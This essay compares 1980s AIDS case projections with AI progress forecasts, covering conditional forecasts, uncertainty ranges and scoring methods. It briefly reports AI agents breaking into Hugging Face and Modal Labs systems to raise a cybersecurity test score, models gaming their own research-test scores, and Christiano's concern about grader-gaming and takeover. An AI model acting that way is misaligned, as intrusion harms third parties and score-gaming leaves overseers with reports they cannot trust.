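AI companies can respond to a warning much faster than the AIDS count could reflect a change in behaviour. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face and Modal Labs while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI paused its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and its CEO, Sam Altman, said the industry might have to pace development to give society time to prepare.

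That pause was a response to an event, but other people acted on forecasts. Later in July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary (Fortune, 2026). In his September essay, Amodei used a forecast for the next 6 to 12 months to argue for a slowdown. He also cited the Hugging Face break-in, so the effect of the forecast is hard to separate from that of the event.

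Few people would have predicted this at the start of the year. In January, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that stopping or substantially slowing AI was "fundamentally untenable" because authoritarian countries would keep going. By June, he was arguing in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions moved too slowly for the pace of AI. His accompanying proposals included mandatory testing and a legal power to block dangerous systems, Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly supported the September call on the day it appeared.

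Subscribers sued six days later. The Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) explains their argument that rivals who agree to progress more slowly than they would under competition reduce the value of what customers pay for. Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering safety talks. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation.

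The threat of such suits may discourage cooperation. An article in Lawfare argues that uncertainty about antitrust law, real or perceived, already discourages AI companies from working together on safety. It also quotes Anthropic as saying it expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Each company's restraint therefore depends on the others', and the law makes it risky for them to coordinate.

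Public support for slowing AI development has not yet visibly slowed progress. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR's review of Anthropic ran from mid-August to late October, so it included the weeks after Amodei's essay. METR found that the company's pace had doubled. This is strong evidence that progress sped up over the year but weak evidence about the essay's effect, because six weeks is too short for a change in research plans to show in the results.

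Companies' self-imposed restrictions were short-lived. OpenAI said in August that it would slow development of Astra because of cybersecurity concerns, but released the model by early October. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, likened the mood that August to a caution flag in motor racing and noted that there was no formal agreement to slow down. By December Amodei had published a second essay, and its proposals include a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

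### Money drawn in by a forecast

Forecasts of rapid AI progress can also speed it up. Data centres take years to plan and build, so companies have to base their decisions to build them on forecasts of demand. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years. AI sales at the time were too small to justify that sum. If investors believe that AI will soon do much more, they pay for computing power, which helps make the forecast come true.

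The size of this effect depends on how fast computing power is already growing. According to earlier figures, effective computing power for the largest training runs grows about twelvefold a year. At that pace, if a forecast persuaded investors to double the computing power behind every future run, any given level would be reached a little over three months sooner. Investors would have to keep adding more each year to change the date much.

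People can respond to the same forecast in opposite ways. A prediction of very powerful AI systems within two years gives someone worried about losing control of AI a reason to slow down, and someone worried about China a reason to hurry. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists the White House's desire to keep the American lead over China among the forces against a slowdown. AI companies have also responded differently. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in November, in what could be the largest such offering ever, but OpenAI said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work.

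Unlike the CDC's statisticians, people who forecast AI often have a stake in how others respond. Berkowitz reports that Amodei's critics said the September essay served Anthropic's market position as much as safety. This criticism is a reason to check the forecasters' earlier forecasts and to prefer evidence from people who do not sell the product. It does not show that the forecast is wrong, because forecasters can be sincere and still benefit.

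So far, responses that speed up AI have probably had more effect than those that slow it down. Companies have already spent money on AI development, while agreements to slow it are mostly still proposals. A serious accident or a new law could quickly reverse this.

### Writing conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast should state any condition that could change the answer before the target date. For AIDS cases in 1991, the spread of treatment mattered much more than new prevention campaigns, but for cases in 2000 both mattered.

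The condition should also be measurable. "If no effective treatment appears" would have been a poor one in 1986, because AZT was effective for a time and people could have argued for years about whether it counted. "If treatment delays AIDS by less than six months on average among all infected people" would have been better. In AI, "if the companies agree to slow down" has the same fault, since their leaders did so publicly in September 2026 and nothing measurable followed. Better conditions for a forecast of AI capability would be:

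- The computing power used for the largest training runs keeps growing by at least a stated factor each year.
- No law limits how much of AI research companies may hand over to AI.
- Government testing delays the release of new models by no more than three months.

The last condition matters only to a forecast of public models. According to Siegler, the White House was planning in August 2026 to vet leading models before wide release. A long review would delay the release of those models without necessarily slowing work inside the companies.

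The forecaster can then give a separate answer for each condition. The table does this for the date when the best AI systems reach a time horizon of one working year. Each row starts from a time horizon of about 40 hours in November 2026, which doubles every 3.6 months until the pace changes in June 2027.

| What happens from June 2027 | Time per doubling | Working-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 3.6 months | Mid-2028 |
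| New investment makes progress 50% faster | 2.4 months | Spring 2028 |
| An agreement halves the pace | 7.2 months | Late summer 2029 |
| Development stops for a year, then resumes | 3.6 months after the stop | Summer 2029 |

In June 2027, 13 months would remain, so a 50% faster pace would bring the date forward by only about four months, while halving the pace would delay it by 13 months. When a forecast event is near, responses to the forecast can therefore delay it by much more than they can hasten it.

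A planner may also want a single number. Suppose a forecaster gives an 85% chance of a working-year horizon by the end of 2028 if the pace does not change, and 10% if an agreement halves the pace. If the chance of such an agreement is 20%, the overall chance is 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 10% = 70%. Publishing all four numbers lets readers who think an agreement is much more likely recalculate the total. It also separates the forecaster's political judgment from the technical one, so that a mistake in one is not taken for a mistake in the other.

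Conditional forecasts are easy to misread as claims about cause. Governments are most likely to restrict AI after an alarming accident, and accidents are more likely when AI is advancing fast. A forecaster might therefore expect more capable AI in 2028 if governments impose limits in 2027 than if they do not, even though the limits slow it down. A minister deciding whether to impose limits instead needs a forecast that compares the same world with and without them. The AZT data could be misread in the same way. The patients who received the drug in 1987 were already sicker than most infected people, so a direct comparison of the two groups would have shown more AIDS among the treated.

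## Stating the uncertainty and scoring the forecasts

Even when every condition attached to a forecast holds, the outcome will differ from the central number, so a forecaster should also say how large the difference could be. Most of the AIDS forecasters gave a range, but they usually calculated it by varying one thing and holding everything else fixed, which made most of the ranges too narrow.

### One source of error at a time

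The best estimates in the 13 national forecasts that GAO reviewed ran from about 120,000 to 400,000 American AIDS cases by the end of 1991. The forecasts' uncertainty ranges allowed for quite different errors.

| What the range allowed for | Forecasters |
|---|---|
| Scatter of past counts around the fitted curve, and error in correcting for late reports | CDC |
| Choice of method or formula | Fuhrer; Hellinger; Pascal |
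| Length of the incubation period | Brookmeyer and Gail; Artzrouni |
| Future spread of infection | Plumley; Cowell and Hoskins; Dahlman's team |

Only Brookmeyer and Damiano mixed two kinds of error, and they stressed that their range still did not cover everything.

A statistical margin like the CDC's leaves out the chance that the curve itself is wrong, which can cause far more error than scatter in the data. Rothenberg showed this by fitting two simple formulas to the case counts up to the end of 1984 and extending them to the end of 1992. A straight line gave 11,068 cases and an exponential gave 9,311,202, while the CDC's provisional count was 284,840.

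Plumley varied only one assumption, whether people changed their risky behaviour, and it hardly affected the number of cases by 1991. The projections from the two micro-level models together therefore ranged only from 240,000 to 256,000, even though the evidence behind them was weak.

Together, the 13 ranges run from 84,000 to 750,000 cases. Doctors had already reported more than 80,000 cases by the end of 1988, so the bottom figure implied that the epidemic would stop almost at once. The top figure implied about 670,000 new cases in three years. GAO concluded that the range was no use for planning health services. Neither end was a serious forecast, since RAND and Brookmeyer both told GAO that their extreme figures were not meant to be plausible.

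A usable range is wider than the one from the largest single error and narrower than the one from adding every error at its limit, because independent errors partly cancel. Suppose the best estimate is 250,000, and that it could be wrong in either direction by a factor of 1.5 because of the incubation period, 1.4 because of the choice of curve and 1.2 because of missing reports. Allowing for the incubation period alone gives a range of 167,000 to 375,000. If all three errors reach their limits in the same direction, the range is 99,000 to 630,000. If the errors are independent, we can combine them by taking the square root of the sum of their squared logarithms and converting the result back to a factor. That factor is about 1.75, which gives a range of 143,000 to 436,000.

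Most of the forecasters' best estimates were close to 250,000, but this agreement was weaker evidence than it looked because all 13 had used the CDC's case reports. One of them, the agency that ran the public insurance programmes, had just added 20% to the CDC's 1986 projection.

### Rewarding narrow ranges that hold

A wide enough range always contains the outcome, so a fair score must also reward narrowness. Statisticians often use the interval score, in which lower is better. For a range meant to contain the outcome 68% of the time, the score is the width of the range plus 6.25 times how far the outcome falls outside it. The multiplier is 2 divided by 0.32, the chance of a miss.

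The table scores four forecast ranges for cumulative AIDS cases through 1991, in thousands. One comes from the statistician Jeremy Taylor, who reviewed a set of extrapolations in 1989. The scores are only illustrative because not all the forecasters described their ranges as 68% ranges.

| Range | Score if the outcome is 237,000 (reported diagnoses) | Score if it is 280,000 (all diagnoses) |
|---|---|---|
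| All 13 forecasts: 84,000–750,000 | 666 | 666 |
| CDC, 1988: 185,000–320,000 | 135 | 135 |
| Taylor: 192,000–224,000 | 113 | 382 |
| Two micro-level models: 240,000–256,000 | 35 | 166 |

Judged by reported diagnoses, the micro-level models score best, even though the outcome was just below their range. If we include diagnoses never reported to the CDC, the CDC's much wider range scores best. A forecaster who isn't sure which count people will use needs a range wide enough for both.

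### The 68% bounds of 1986

Morgan and Curran also published bounds for each year of the Coolfont projection. The bounds accounted for the scatter of the counts and the error introduced by adjusting and transforming them, and were valid only if the quadratic curve held for the whole period. The table compares the bounds with the CDC's estimates of reportable diagnoses, made between 1988 and 1992, and with its count as of the end of 1995, which includes people who qualified only under later definitions of AIDS.

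| Year of diagnosis | 68% range | Estimate from 1988–92 | Count at end of 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 14,800–16,400 | 17,100 | 19,231 |
| 1987 | 21,000–25,000 | 25,200 | 28,881 |
| 1988 | 27,000–36,000 | 34,900 | 35,776 |
| 1989 | 33,000–51,000 | 40,300 | 42,801 |
| 1990 | 40,000–69,000 | 43,700 | 48,357 |
| 1991 | 46,000–92,000 | 49,000 | 58,991 |

On either count, four of the six outcomes fall inside the range, almost exactly the share expected from 68% bounds. But this is closer to one test than six, because the projection followed a single rising curve and an error in one year tended to carry into the next.

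The result also depends on the definition of AIDS. By 1999 late additions had raised the 1988 count to 36,064, just above the forecast's upper bound for that year. Under the narrow 1986 definition, which misses some patients after 1987, about 29,000 people were diagnosed in 1990 and 31,000 in 1991, both well below the forecast's lower bounds.

The ranges missed the outcome only in the nearest years, 1986 and 1987. A curve fitted to five years of data gives a narrow statistical margin for the next few months, so the 1986 range extended only 4% above the projection. The wider AIDS definition adopted in 1987 raised the counts by more than that. By the estimate made in 1988, the outcome exceeded the upper bound by only 700 cases in 1986 and 200 in 1987. The 1991 range was wide enough to contain the outcome despite the new definition and a wrong curve, though its bounds did not explicitly allow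 for either.

The outcome should fall outside a 68% range about one time in three, so readers who treat the range as the limits of what is possible will often be surprised. For 1991, a 95% range would have been about twice as wide, from roughly 18,000 to 110,000.

### Four projections in six years

The CDC published new projections in 1988, 1990 and 1992. Rothenberg notes that the estimates started too high and fell gradually to meet the counts. The table shows this for two years. All the figures except the first include diagnoses that were never reported to the CDC.

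| Published | For 1991 | For 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 74,000 (46,000–92,000), reported cases only | |
| 1988 | 71,000 (21,000–94,000) | 80,000 (13,000–119,000) |
| 1990 | 56,000–71,000 | 58,000–85,000 |
| 1992 | 58,000 (estimate of actual diagnoses) | 47,000–77,000 |

The 1992 report by Karon and colleagues put AIDS diagnoses in the first half of that year at about 30,000, or 60,000 a year. At that rate, the 1988 projection for 1992 was about 33% too high, the midpoint of the 1990 range was 19% too high, and the midpoint of the 1992 range was 3% too high.

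Some of this improvement came only from forecasting closer to the target date. At about three years ahead, the later forecast was worse: the 1986 projection was 12% too high for 1989, and the 1988 projection was 22% too high for 1991. However, the CDC based the 1988 projection only on cases diagnosed before July 1987, so it was forecasting four years past its last data. At that distance, the error fell from 33% for the 1986 projection to 22% for the 1988 one.

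The *Report of the Workgroup on Epidemiology and Surveillance* had warned that forecasts approaching five years were less reliable than those for two or three. Its ranges were wider than those published in 1986, partly because the new definition made past trends harder to extend. The top of its range for 1992 was nine times the bottom, so, like GAO's combined range, it was no help to a hospital.

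The report also checked its extrapolation with a back-calculation. The two projections differed by only 4% to 6% in every year, and both were too high. Both methods used the same case counts, which ended just as growth slowed, so their agreement did not show that either was right.

In 1990 the CDC began setting its ranges by taking the smallest and largest results from several extrapolations and back-calculations, some of which allowed for treatment and for different numbers of new infections, as Karon and colleagues explain. The middle of the range for 1992 was 17% below the 1988 projection. The range for 1991 shrank from 73,000 cases wide to 15,000 and still contained the outcome, though near the bottom. In 1992 the CDC used three back-calculations and included each one's margin of error. Its range for 1994 was wide, from 43,000 to 93,000, because treatment and recent infections had made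 it hard to predict even two years ahead.

### How AI forecasters have done

AI forecasters have a shorter record. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, and asked 172 questions about long-term dangers to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* discusses the 38 questions whose answers are now known, including some on AI benchmarks. On those questions, the two groups were about equally accurate overall, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

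Experts looked better than superforecasters on AI. On average, superforecasters had given a 9.7% probability to the AI outcomes that later occurred, and experts had given 24.6%, according to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. When an event happens, a forecast of 9.7% scores 0.82, one of 24.6% scores 0.57, and one of 50% scores 0.25.

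But these averages cover only events that happened. A forecaster who gives each of ten events a 10% chance and sees one occur has judged well but still scores badly on that one. The experts may also have given higher probabilities to AI advances that did not happen. Questions about when AI will do something add another bias, because they can be scored early only if the event happens early. Early studies of the incubation period of AIDS had the same problem.

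Questions with a fixed date avoid that bias. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median forecasts of benchmark scores with the results. Forecasters expected 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the best score was 40.7%. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks, they expected 60% and AI reached 72.6%. Epoch AI first reported 66.3%, so the correction doubled the miss. The largest miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where the forecast was 20 points too low.

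Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) scored 18 months of forecasts on a wider set of questions. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July.

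The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That 48% hit rate is hard to interpret without probabilities, because it would be poor for predictions made with 90% confidence but excellent for long shots. *Hurtling through 2026* is better designed because it includes probabilities. For each of five fields, such as mathematics and video, the forecaster named one task that AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and a harder one with about a 20% chance. If those judgements are sound, AI should do about four of the five easier tasks and one of the five harder ones.

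Individual successful forecasts are weak evidence of skill because people look for them afterwards. In Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead writer of *AI 2027*, assesses an essay he wrote in 2021. The essay attracts attention partly because Kokotajlo later became well known, and nobody has collected the 2021 essays of people who didn't become well known.

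### Long-range views in 2022 and 2026

The tournament's long-range forecasts cannot be scored yet, but Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, checked them for consistency. Forecasters estimated when a single system would pass four tests, including a two-hour conversation in which judges try to tell it from a person. The superforecasters' median was 2060 (90% range 2035 to 2120), and the AI experts' was 2046. But in a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or an equally profound change.

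The definitions explain some of that difference, but not all the inconsistencies. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2070, yet 38% agreed that it would arrive by the end of 2072. Discussion reduced the standard deviation of the superforecasters' dates for the four-test system by 38%, while the AI experts' spread grew by 35%. Forecasters can persuade one another and still converge on a wrong date.

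In November 2026 informed people still disagreed widely:

- **Dwarkesh Patel**, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, had earlier in the year put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics.
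- **Ege Erdil**, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate on Patel's podcast, gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.
- **Paul Christiano**, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'*. Christiano worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of real help, and that they are learning to game the grading.

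These three dates are for different events. Patel is forecasting what AI will be able to do, Erdil is forecasting automation, and Christiano is forecasting a loss of control, which would require very capable AI but not the automation of every job. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, whose medians were 2050 and 2047, forecast a fourth event, AGI under the strict definition described earlier.

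Patel's reasoning is strongest for AI research, much of which is programming that a computer can check, and weaker for fields where feedback is slow. The failures of AI models at open-ended research, described earlier, fit Erdil's longer median better. In one of those tests the models also gamed their own scores, which supports part of Christiano's concern, though gaming a benchmark is far from taking control of anything. Erdil's 20% can be scored at the end of 2028, but a probability of "high" is too vague to score.

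### What a short record can show

Even then, one result will not settle much. Suppose another forecaster gives the same event a 70% chance, compared with Erdil's 20%. If it has not happened by 2029, that outcome was 80% likely on Erdil's view and 30% likely on the other, so it favours Erdil by a factor of 2.7. A reader who had thought the two views equally credible should then give Erdil's a 73% probability. If the event does happen, it favours the other forecaster by a factor of 3.5.

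Many results from the same 18 months are not much more useful for judging forecasts than one result. If AI progress speeds up, benchmark scores, revenue and the length of tasks that AI can complete will all exceed forecasts, and a reviewer may count the same surprise a dozen times. The Coolfont projection likewise missed in each of its first two years for much the same reason.

Forecast errors can also change direction. Someone scoring the Coolfont AIDS projection in 1988 would have found it too low for both completed years, but it turned out too high for the later ones.

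AI forecasts have mostly been too low since 2022, and whether they stay too low depends on the cause. Superforecasters may give too much weight to how slowly technologies usually change, and they could keep doing so until they deliberately correct for it. But if they erred mainly because progress sped up after 2024, a forecaster who now uses the faster trend has already corrected for it. Raising the forecast again because past ones were too low would count the same evidence twice. Patel's view has already moved a long way in one year, so Patel's past errors are a poor guide to the direction of the next one.

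### Combining, widening and revising

After the 1989 workshop, Karon and colleagues recommended that analysts state the sources of error behind every estimate, test how sensitive the estimate is to their assumptions, and combine the results into one overall statement of uncertainty. AI forecasters can follow the same steps.

Forecasters should combine probabilities rather than dates. Suppose a trend points to 2029, a simulation to 2035 and a survey to 2050. The average date is 2038, which none of the methods supports. If the methods instead give a 60%, 35% and 10% chance of the event by the end of 2030, the average is 35%, and the combined forecast still allows for the event happening early or late. A method with a better record can be given more weight, but a few years of results justify only a modest difference.

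The methods also need to use different data, or their agreement will mean as little as the CDC's did in 1988. A forecaster who already uses METR's time horizon would therefore learn more from graded samples of ordinary work, such as Epoch AI's, than from another benchmark with the same weaknesses.

A range that accounts for model error includes other plausible curves as well as the error around the preferred one. At 3.6 months per doubling, METR's time horizon should reach about 400 hours by November 2027, as calculated earlier. Changing the doubling time by 10% in either direction gives about 320 to 500 hours. If the doubling time could also return to seven months, or each doubling could take 20% less time than the last, the range becomes 130 to 1,200 hours.

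That range is as wide, in proportion, as the one GAO found useless, but it is easier to use when expressed as dates. The horizon reaches 400 hours in about September 2027 on the fastest of these paths and October 2028 on the slowest. A government deciding when a new testing regime must be ready can plan for that 13-month window, but it should also allow for a date outside it, since all three paths assume that growth continues.

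Forecasters can also use past errors to decide how wide their ranges should be. The CDC's projections were about 12% to 22% too high three years ahead and 22% to 33% too high four years from their last data. With enough such results, a forecaster could base the range at each distance on past errors at that distance. AI forecasters have hardly any results beyond three years, so their ranges for 2035 or 2050 have to rely on judgement.

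In 1988 the CDC planned to review its projections about once a year, but it published them every two years. AI forecasters need shorter intervals for some targets. Cotra's January 2026 forecast of the time horizon looked too low within seven weeks, so quarterly updates make sense for that target. Annual updates are enough for employment because the data arrive slowly. Setting the dates in advance stops forecasters from revising only when the latest news is dramatic.

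Each revision should keep the earlier forecast beside the new one, with the target worded identically. Readers can then compare forecasts made equally far ahead of their outcomes, and see whether forecasters are improving or are only predicting less far ahead.
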